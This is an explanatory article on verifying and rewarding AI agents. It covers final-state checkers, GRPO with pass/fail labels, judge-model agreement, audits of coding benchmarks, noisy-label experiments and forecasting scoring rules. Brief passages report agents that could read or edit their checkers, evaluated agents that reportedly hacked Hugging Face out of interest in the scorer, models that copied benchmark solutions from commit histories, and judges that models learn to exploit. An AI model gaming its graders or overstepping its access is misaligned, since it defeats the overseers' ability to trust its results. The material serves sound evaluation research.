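Each task has its own extractor Δₓ, which takes the starting state, the final state and the trajectory ρ. For the hotel booking, e would contain the new room type, the refund and the closed ticket. In practice, the software first compares hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) of the final and expected databases. If the hashes differ, it lists the fields that don't match.

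Each check then returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

V = c₁(s_end, e, ρ) × c₂(s_end, e, ρ) × … × cₘ(s_end, e, ρ)

Suppose the booking task had four checks: the room is unchanged, there is no refund, the ticket is waiting for approval, and no other customer's records have changed. If the scores are multiplied, an agent that made the unapproved change would get 0 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0, and one that left the booking alone but wrongly closed the ticket would get 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. Averaging the scores would give them 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying hides the difference between a bad failure and a near miss, but an agent that improperly refunds money never earns a reward for passing other checks.

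On 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict depends only on the records. On the other 30, a small model also answers a yes/no question about the agent's final message, such as whether it disclosed confidential information about a hotel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that on the 477 tasks, an agent that does the right thing but describes it wrongly to the user still passes.

They accept this to keep the verdict free of a judging model's variability. Their data show that the opposite policy, passing any attempt that looks successful, would work badly. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 attempts failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent had changed something, got no explicit error from its last tool call, and finished with a clean closing message. A checker that accepted those three signs as success would have given 53,697 false passes. Only 41,827 attempts succeeded, so at least 56% of the passes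 would have been false.

### What the checks have to get right

A checker should accept every valid route to the result. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a bad test for a task in which a traveller wants a quiet room. The test requires the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, modify the booking and update the ticket, in that order. An agent that looked at the ticket first, or skipped the profile because it wasn't needed, would wrongly fail. The better test checks for the request on the booking and the right resolution on the ticket. Some benchmarks, however, compare tool calls with a reference. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which classifies benchmarks by type of check, lists API-Bank and two others under this method.

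ThinkingBox allows an agent many routes through a task, but each task has only one correct final state. Li and colleagues left out tasks with several defensible resolutions, which makes the labels cleaner but excludes a good deal of office work.

An attempt has to count as a failure if it lacks an expected effect or has an unwanted one. In the quiet-room task, for example, the agent may tell the traveller that it has added the request when the field on the booking is still empty. Unwanted effects are easier to overlook, because a test for the requested change will pass even if the agent also changed something else. LoWAgent therefore checks for unintended changes wherever a task implies that only certain things should change. In ThinkingBox, 25% of the failed attempts lacked an expected effect, 43% had an unwanted one, such as a duplicate record, and some had both.

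The definition of success should also include policy limits, because software often allows actions that a company forbids. Li and colleagues describe a customer who asks her insurer for more time to pay $210. Her record shows two payment arrangements in the past year, the maximum for her type of account. The agent reads this, notes it on the ticket and grants a third, so the attempt fails even though every tool call works.

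A policy may also require something the user never mentioned. Suppose a customer asks about the status of her ticket for a parcel that the carrier marked as delivered but that never arrived. The agent finds the ticket and describes it correctly, and she thanks it. The agent still fails the task because it didn't put the ticket on hold, which the policy requires while the carrier investigates. It would have passed if the label were based on her satisfaction.

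The environment has to return to the same state before each attempt. If the insurance agent's third arrangement stayed in the database, the agent would start its next attempt with three on record and face a different task, so GRPO's comparison between attempts would make little sense. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), another agent benchmark, a checking agent rebuilds each environment twice from a clean state and compares snapshots of the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. ThinkingBox starts fresh tool processes with the original records for every attempt, even when many attempts run at once.

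Crashes can still happen after a clean start, and designers differ in how they count them. Li and colleagues count system errors as failed attempts in their reported scores. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation describes a version that reports infrastructure failures separately. Separating them is clearly better for training, because if a server goes down and the attempt gets a 0, GRPO pushes the model away from whatever it happened to be doing.

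Measurements need repeating as well. Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, 66.50%. It passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, for a pass^20 of 47.53%, never passed 106, and had mixed results on 160. If its chance of passing had been 66.5% on every task, the expected pass^20 would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, so its successes are concentrated on tasks that it passes reliably.

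Kimi-K3's pass@1 was only nine points lower, at 57.37%, but it passed just 68 tasks every time. It had mixed results on 408. For a company choosing an agent, that is a serious weakness. For someone training the model with GRPO, it is useful, since those are the tasks where attempts in a group tend to get different labels. (Counts of tasks are the fairest comparison here, because for most of the other models the paper's pass^20 is an estimate that gives some credit to a task with 19 passes.)

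Even a perfect record over 20 attempts doesn't prove that an agent is dependable, because an agent with a 95% chance of success on each attempt has a 36% chance of passing all 20. Repeating attempts also costs money. Li and colleagues estimate that the 10,140 attempts by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3,200.

Finally, the agent must not be able to read or edit the checker. An agent that can read the checks can work towards passing them instead of doing the task, and one that can edit them can pass without doing the task. In Hugging Face's version, the agent can list tools, call them and send messages, while the test code, the extracted effects and the grading details stay inside the environment. DuMateBench's designers also hide their evaluation materials and check that protected files are intact. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and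 Greenblatt (2026) judged that interest in the scorer was a main motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR.

### Training on the verdict

Because V is a 0 or a 1, it can serve directly as the reward in GRPO. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way. The reward was zero at every step of an attempt until the end, when it was V.

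They first had to find tasks that would give mixed labels. They let the untrained model try each candidate task several times, estimated its chance of success, and sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty. They discarded tasks with an estimate below 8% or at least 90%. This left 187 training tasks, none of which were among the 507 in the benchmark. During training, they also replaced any group whose attempts all got the same label.

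Kundu and Milletari report that after 50 training steps, the number of benchmark tasks that the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. On the hotel task, the model had previously made the unapproved change in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20.

An outcome label could teach a model to wait for approval. Suppose a training task requires approval, and two of eight attempts wait for it and pass. GRPO then reinforces those two attempts at the expense of the other six, without anyone having to tell the model which step was wrong.

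However, the label would be the same whether the model had learned to seek approval or to avoid changing bookings, since either would leave this booking unchanged. The wider results count against the second explanation. The model's pass@1 on all 104 hotel tasks, many of which require a change, rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. It also rose by 4 to 15 points in the other four domains.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts |
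|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 51.70% | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 60.78% | 107 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 |

After training, the small model had a slightly higher pass@1 than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the number of tasks it passed on every attempt was less than half of Astra's. Pass@1 is an average, so it doesn't show this difference in consistency.

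The same team built the benchmark and the training tasks. The model was trained and tested in the same sandbox, with the same kind of tools, simulated user and hidden checks. The training and test tasks were separate, so the model could not have memorised the 507 answers, but it could still have learned conventions particular to ThinkingBox, such as how to close a ticket or when to end a conversation. The rise from 38 to 107 is therefore good evidence that training on a final-state label can make an agent more reliable in one kind of environment, but weaker evidence about a real company's systems, whose policies and users may be much messier.

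### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Most organisations don't have a resettable copy of their business database. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal tried to keep the final-state check without building one. In their system, language models play the user and the tools. Another model reads the conversation and the tool calls and infers what the records would now contain. A judging model then compares this inferred state with the expected one.

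They used the judge's passes to choose training data for a 30-billion-parameter model, which completed 65.6% of its goals before training. Fine-tuning on its own successes raised this to 67.1%, a gain that is hard to distinguish from chance with only 51 test scenarios. Fine-tuning on successes by GPT-5, a stronger model, raised it to 77.3%. The second gain is large, but the same judge selected the training data and measured the result. If the judge tends to pass runs that end with a certain kind of message, the model may have learned to write such messages as well as to do the tasks better, and either change would raise its score.

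How much this matters depends on how well such judges agree with people. Chuang and colleagues report agreement of over 90% between their judges and two human experts. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports somewhat lower agreement on 50 instances. Li and colleagues compared labels from two models with those of human reviewers, but the labels recorded whether the simulated user had made things up, not whether the task had succeeded.

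| Study | What the model judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the goal, and whether the simulators made things up | Over 90% |
| *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* | Final result | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* | Intermediate steps | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the simulated user's reply had support | 92 to 96 of 120 (77% to 80%) |

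The two human reviewers in Li and colleagues' audit agreed on 95% of the replies before discussing them, so the question was not too vague to answer consistently. The models' mistakes in the sample were all replies wrongly flagged, a pattern that a single percentage would not show. The reviewers agreed with the models on all 60 of the sampled replies that the models had cleared, but on only about half of the 60 that the models had flagged.

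The share of a judge's passes that are false depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both successes and failures. If the agent succeeds at two-thirds of its attempts, about 5% of the judge's passes are false. If it succeeds at only a fifth, the judge passes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all attempts correctly and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 wrongly, so 31% of its passes are false. The judge's passes are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where developers most want training data.

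Replacing the judge with code doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared expert labels on web agents' attempts with the benchmarks' own rules and with a judge based on GPT-4o. The judge overestimated the success of nearly every agent, while the rules consistently underestimated it. On two benchmarks, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking. These models are older, but the fault is in the tests, which would still wrongly fail a newer agent that took an unexpected but valid route.

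Rubrics are attractive for training mainly because they allow partial credit. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tool-use tasks. A judging model marked each item on a task's rubric, and the reward was the share of essential items that passed. An attempt that completed three of five essential items got 0.6, whereas multiplying pass/fail checks together would have given 0. More than 85% of the attempts didn't fully solve their task, so a pass/fail reward would have left many groups of attempts with no differences in reward to learn from.

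After training, the model satisfied at least three-quarters of the rubric on 17.3% of tasks in MCP Atlas, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, up from 7.7% before. This is a substantial gain, although Scale, which employs Dumitru and colleagues, built the training dataset and offers it to customers.

Partial credit can reinforce an agent's mistakes along with its successes, as one of the paper's sample attempts shows. The agent had to compare the number of billing complaints in two months, find out when a certain employee last logged in, and calculate some customer feedback scores. It found the employee, but then looked for the feedback in a tool for share prices and wrongly reported that billing complaints had fallen by 100%. Credit for finding the employee is reasonable. But GRPO applies one advantage to the whole attempt, so if this attempt scored above its group's average, training would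 also reinforce the use of the wrong tool and the false statistic.

Li and colleagues dealt with the shortage of mixed labels by choosing tasks that the model could sometimes solve, which let them keep a strict pass/fail reward. A pass/fail reward is safer when a half-finished job does harm, as when a refund goes out before anyone has approved it. Partial credit makes more sense for research and reporting, where three correct findings out of five are still useful, and for tasks that the model can't yet complete.

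One task can also use both approaches. For the quiet room, Microsoft uses code to check the booking and the ticket, and uses a judging model only to check whether the agent's reply says that the request is subject to availability. An agent can phrase that in many ways, so an exact text match would fail some correct replies. But the question is narrow enough that a person can check a sample of the judging model's answers in a few minutes.

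## Checking the labels, and what wrong ones do

To predict how a checker's mistakes will affect training, a developer needs two error rates rather than a single rate of agreement with people. The *false-pass rate* a is the share of failed attempts that the checker passes, and the *false-fail rate* b is the share of successful attempts that it fails.

### Estimating the error rates

People can estimate both rates by judging a random sample of attempts, as long as it includes both passes and fails. Reviewing only the passes, which become training data, gives no information about b.

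Suppose a checker passes 400 attempts and fails 600. Reviewers examine 100 random attempts from each group and find that 15 of the passes really failed and 10 of the fails really succeeded. Scaled up, that makes 60 false and 340 true passes, and 60 false and 540 true fails. So a, the share of failed attempts that the checker passed, is 60/(60 + 540) = 10%, and b, the share of successful attempts that it failed, is 60/(60 + 340) = 15%. The share of passes that are false (also 15% here) differs from a and is more useful to somebody who plans to fine-tune on the passes.

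These estimates need confidence intervals. With 15 errors in a sample of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 23%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 100 decisions by a model they used to clean their data and found no mistakes. They still reported an upper limit of 3% on the model's error rate, because a higher rate would produce at least one mistake in more than 95% of such samples.

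Reviewers should not know the checker's verdict or whether a person or a model did the work. The sample should also include some work already known to be good, to measure how many mistakes the reviewers themselves make.

For code, developers can also look for false passes by writing stricter tests and running them on stored patches that passed. In the moto example, a test that counted the returned rules would catch an empty patch that passed the old test. The new tests should also run on the developers' own repair, because a test that rejects a correct repair creates false fails. This method finds only the faults that the new tests cover, so it gives a lower limit on the number of false passes.

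A second checker can also be used to estimate the number of false fails. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strict program to check maths answers and had a small language model recheck a random fraction of the rejected ones. If the model rechecks a fifth of the rejections and overturns 30, the estimate is 150 false fails. The estimate depends on the second checker's accuracy, and the method treats every pass as correct.

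### What audits of coding tests found

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects, with tests taken from the developers' repairs. OpenAI released it in 2024 after having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked the faults they flagged. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) still had material faults in their tests or descriptions.

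In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests for the code-checking tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't in the problem description. For example, one change to the maths library sympy fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.

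OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct work makes a problem look hard, so the sample is likely to contain more faulty tests than the full set, and the 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 problems. If the other 362 were all sound, the overall share would be 82/500, or 16.4%, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated. The selection also makes false passes harder to find, because the audit didn't cover the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, and any problem with very weak tests would probably be among them.

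OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers using AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag would raise that figure.

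*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit of the full set, reports that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This range may be lower than OpenAI's 30% partly because OpenAI also counts solvable tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

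Models can pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, that model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Others may have required knowledge that the task didn't supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue did not, and connected it with a later version of the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

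Software projects also require more of a patch than passing the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch they saw. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

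The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% gets 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

In an earlier study, METR compared test results with code review by its own staff, using one model and 18 tasks. Those tasks were much harder, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines versus about 17 in the 2026 study, so the results are not directly comparable. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's agents may do better.

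Some of the passing patches that maintainers rejected in METR's study failed to fix the bug or broke other code, so they were false passes by any reasonable definition. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and the label on those is wrong only if the task was to write code that the project would accept. METR's result therefore doesn't show that half of the passes are false.

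METR also looked briefly for false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. OpenAI's 82 faulty problems are those whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR counted only issues on which the tests *had* rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The pylint tests, for example, produce no false fail when an agent's patch is wrong anyway. METR's estimate of one issue in 27 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 18%.

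### What random errors do to training

Let z be the true result of an attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A failed attempt passes with probability a, and a successful one passes with probability 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

expected label = a + (1 − a − b) × z

The constant a is the same for every attempt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. That leaves the true result multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a successful attempt scores on average 0.6 more than a failed one, instead of 1. If a + b = 1, successes and failures pass equally often and the model learns nothing from the labels. If a + b is greater than 1, failures pass more often than successes, and training makes the model worse.

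GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the labels. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between good and bad attempts is then

gap = (1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of attempts that pass. Suppose half of the attempts truly succeed. With perfect labels, q = 0.5 and the gap is 1/0.5 = 2.0 standard deviations. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, q = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the gap is 0.6/√0.24, or about 1.2.

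The same checker does more damage on very hard and very easy tasks:

| True success rate | Gap with perfect labels | Gap with a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 1.8 | 73% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1.3 | Under 1% |

On the hard task, nearly three-quarters of the passes are false, but a good attempt is still seven times as likely to pass as a bad one, so the gap is positive and GRPO can learn from the labels. The same labels would be terrible for fine-tuning on successes, because most of the training examples would be failed attempts.

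Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and flipping the labels at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False-pass rate a | False-fail rate b | 1 − a − b | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
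| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the formula closely, including the collapse when a + b passes 1. False passes also did more harm than false fails with the same total. The formula gives one reason for this. At a true success rate of 12.8%, the gap is about 1.6 with b = 0.7 and about 0.7 with a = 0.7. (In practice the difference is smaller, because with so many false fails most groups of eight contain no pass at all.)

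Rad and colleagues go further and argue that random errors only slow learning down. They predict that training will eventually reach the same accuracy as with perfect labels, as long as a + b is below 1. Their experiment is consistent with this prediction but doesn't establish it, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when those with noisy labels were still behind.

### Errors that a model can learn

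The derivation assumes that every failed attempt has the same chance of being marked as a pass, whatever it contains, and that every successful attempt has the same chance of being marked as a failure. No kind of bad attempt then benefits more than another from false passes. But most checkers are programs that make the same mistake every time they see the same thing.

Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges passed 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a line such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Suppose a judge passes 60% of the wrong answers with this opening and 10% of the others, and that only 5% of the model's wrong answers have it at first. An audit would then find a false-pass rate, a, of 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12.5%, which looks tolerable. But the opening makes a wrong answer six times as likely to pass, so training will make it more common.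 Once every answer begins that way, a is 60%, and the audit's figure is out of date even though the judge hasn't changed. If b stays at 30%, the factor 1 − a − b falls from 0.575 to 0.1.

False fails can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Suppose five of eight attempts at the pylint issue are correct, but only one passes because it happens to use the name `get_annotation`, which the test requires. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other four correct attempts get −0.38, the same as the three wrong ones. Training would favour guessing or remembering the name over fixing the bug. A test that rejects all eight attempts would be less harmful, because a group with identical labels has no effect on the model.

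Cai and colleagues tested errors of this sort. They marked wrong maths answers as right 20% of the time. They marked right answers as wrong 5% of the time if they were in a standard format, and 45% of the time if they were in a riskier one, such as a decimal. The same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. The two rates add up to at most 0.65, so the formula for random errors predicts slower learning but not harm. But a small Qwen model trained on these labels averaged 17.6% on six maths benchmarks, down from 20.3% before training.

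### How much noise training tolerates

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, made the strongest claim that training can tolerate wrong labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, with an answer key containing only answers labelled as incorrect. According to Zhu and Kang, this improved the model's results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by up to 24%, and fell less than 5% short of training on correct answers. Shao and colleagues also saw large gains from random rewards, which have a + b = 1 and so contain no information about which answers are right. They suggested that training had brought out ways of reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text.

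That explanation attributes the effect to the base model, which fits their finding that other model families, such as Llama, mostly gained little. Wu and colleagues replied later in 2025 that the test data were contaminated. Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 questions from their opening words, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. Random rewards did not help it on newly generated arithmetic problems. If a model has partly memorized a test, a higher score may mean only that training has made it better at retrieving the answers.

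Zhu and Kang found a different problem, in the training data. They checked 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had labelled as incorrect, and 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking program had not recognised the same answer in another form. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each question, compared the supposedly wrong answers with the lists, and removed 16.4% of the dataset. (This is much less than 8 in 20, so either the first sample was unlucky or some correct answers remain.)

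After training on the cleaned set of wrong answers, the same model scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. On two other competitions it scored 10.0% and 8.5% lower. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Using random numbers as the answer key was worse still, and left the model less accurate than before training. This differs from giving random rewards, because with a random key a correct answer almost never passes, and nearly every attempt that passes is a wrong answer that happens to match.

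The following month, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argued the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for the whole group of attempts with a set probability. Late in training, models with up to 20% of groups reversed scored within 1 point of the model with clean labels, and at 30% the loss was 2 points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Scores fell sharply at 40% and above.

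Both papers can be right, because they studied different kinds of error. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A, so with a 20% chance of reversal the average advantage is 0.8A − 0.2A = 0.6A, which has the same sign as A. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors on each pass through the data, so a problem with reversed labels on one pass would usually have correct ones on the next. But a wrong answer key is wrong on every pass. In Zhu and Kang's data, the same model had also produced the wrong answers, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the right one.

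Plesner and colleagues' own results show that the type of error matters. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, the outcome depended heavily on the judge:

| Labels used in training | Score with these labels | Score with better labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 10% of groups reversed | 89.1% | 90.0% | 48.7% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter judge | 87.1% | 90.0% | 48.7% |
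| Plesner and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter judge | 70.4% | 90.0% | 48.7% |
| Cai and colleagues, errors that depend on format | 17.6% | 31.6% | 20.3% |

In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the better labels come from running the tests, and in Cai and colleagues' they come from an ordinary rule-based checker. The judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made, and there was only one training run with each, so these rows can't separate the two causes. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may also come from formatting, because the runs with reversed labels still correctly penalized answers without a proper code block.

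A developer therefore can't tell whether training will work just from knowing that a + b is, say, 0.3. If the errors are close to random, learning will be somewhat slower, and more attempts can make up for it. If the errors depend on something the model controls, such as format, wording or a guessable name, more training may make the problem worse. Reviewers can look for this by comparing error rates between work with and without such features, in addition to measuring the overall rate, and by repeating the audit on new attempts as the model changes.

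Correcting for the errors mathematically is attractive because it needs only the two error rates, a and b. Cai and colleagues replace each label with (label − a)/(1 − a − b), which on average equals the true result. In GRPO this alone would have no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so they use the corrected number directly in the update. With the format-dependent errors, this raised the average from 17.6% to 31.2%, and a variant that needs only b reached 31.9%. But the corrected runs also skipped GRPO's normal scaling, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the correction.

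Zhu and Kang tested the variant that needs only b, and four other modifications of GRPO, on data with half of the answer keys wrong. None did noticeably better than plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3% below training on clean data. This is expected when the errors are tied to particular questions, because an average error rate doesn't show which questions have the wrong key.

Repairing the labels takes more work but doesn't depend on the errors being random. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language requests into database queries. One author proposed corrections, another verified them, and they changed 372 of the 600. Five models trained on the original version scored 5% to 12% lower than the same models trained on the corrected one.

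## Outcomes that come late or depend on luck

The checkers described so far can score an attempt as soon as it ends. For many jobs, the result comes later and from outside the computer, such as whether a forecast event happens, a trade makes money, an experiment works or a customer buys. Even an accurate label may then be weak evidence about the attempt, because the agent controlled only part of what happened, and the result can be good after a poor decision or bad after a sound one.

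### Judging a decision by its result

People often judge a decision more harshly when bad luck leads to a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information both times.

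Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful version 0.70 higher on average. This may understate the effect, because each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, did not have participants rate both versions and again found that results affected the ratings.

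*Outcome bias* is judging a decision partly by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. An outcome reward goes further, since it depends only on the result. Baron and Hershey accept that results are informative over a series of similar decisions, and training relies on this. Luck that is unrelated to the agent's choices averages out over many tasks, much as random label errors do.

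It takes a lot of tasks, though. Suppose one policy, or way of acting, succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at 5% significance, the number of independent tasks needed for each policy is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each policy needs roughly 390 tasks. A company that gives each of two sales agents five leads a week would need a year and a half to collect that many, plus the time the last customers take to decide. With only 20 tasks each, the worse policy does at least as well as the better one about a third of the time.

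Training doesn't need this much certainty before each update, because it makes many small updates whose errors partly cancel. But the calculation shows that a single result provides little information.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is a good place to study the problem, because the outcome is usually clear in the end and the model's answer rarely affects it. The *Brier score* of a forecast is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For an event whose true probability is 0.7, three possible forecasts score as follows:

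| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. The score of the 0.7 forecast differs by 0.40 depending on whether the event happens, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The 0.6 forecast scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten.

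If p is the true probability, the expected Brier score of a forecast q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². No forecaster can reduce the first term, but the second is zero when q equals p. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, as it does here. The simpler rule |q − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, isn't proper. If p is 0.7, the expected error under this rule is 0.42 for the honest forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.0, so training would favour false certainty. Developers therefore usually reward forecasts with the negative of the Brier score.

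Standard GRPO can undo this. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and half of a group's attempts forecast 0.9 while the other half forecast 1.0. If the event happens, 1.0 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores better by 0.19. On average 0.9 does better, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns either gap into an advantage of +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The forecast of 1.0 then gets +1 nine times in ten and −1 only once, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

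Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% were in those tenths, but some answers turned into gibberish or mixed English with Chinese. Penalties for such text reduced the problem.

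### Training on resolved questions

Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price therefore serves as an estimate of the event's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

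The same company, Lightning Rod Labs, later compared scoring rules. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 questions from news events, with a different proper scoring rule in each run. The table gives Brier scores and *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

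| Experiment | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Brier reward, GRPO without the division | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| 2026, Brier reward | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| 2026, logarithmic reward | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.043 |
| 2026, Beta(8,8) reward | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.095 |

In the 2026 test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.204. The untrained model did modestly better, and training roughly doubled the margin. Training with the Beta(8,8) rule, which is also proper but puts most of its weight on errors near 50%, barely improved calibration. So the choice of proper rule can matter, although the main comparison used one training run per rule.

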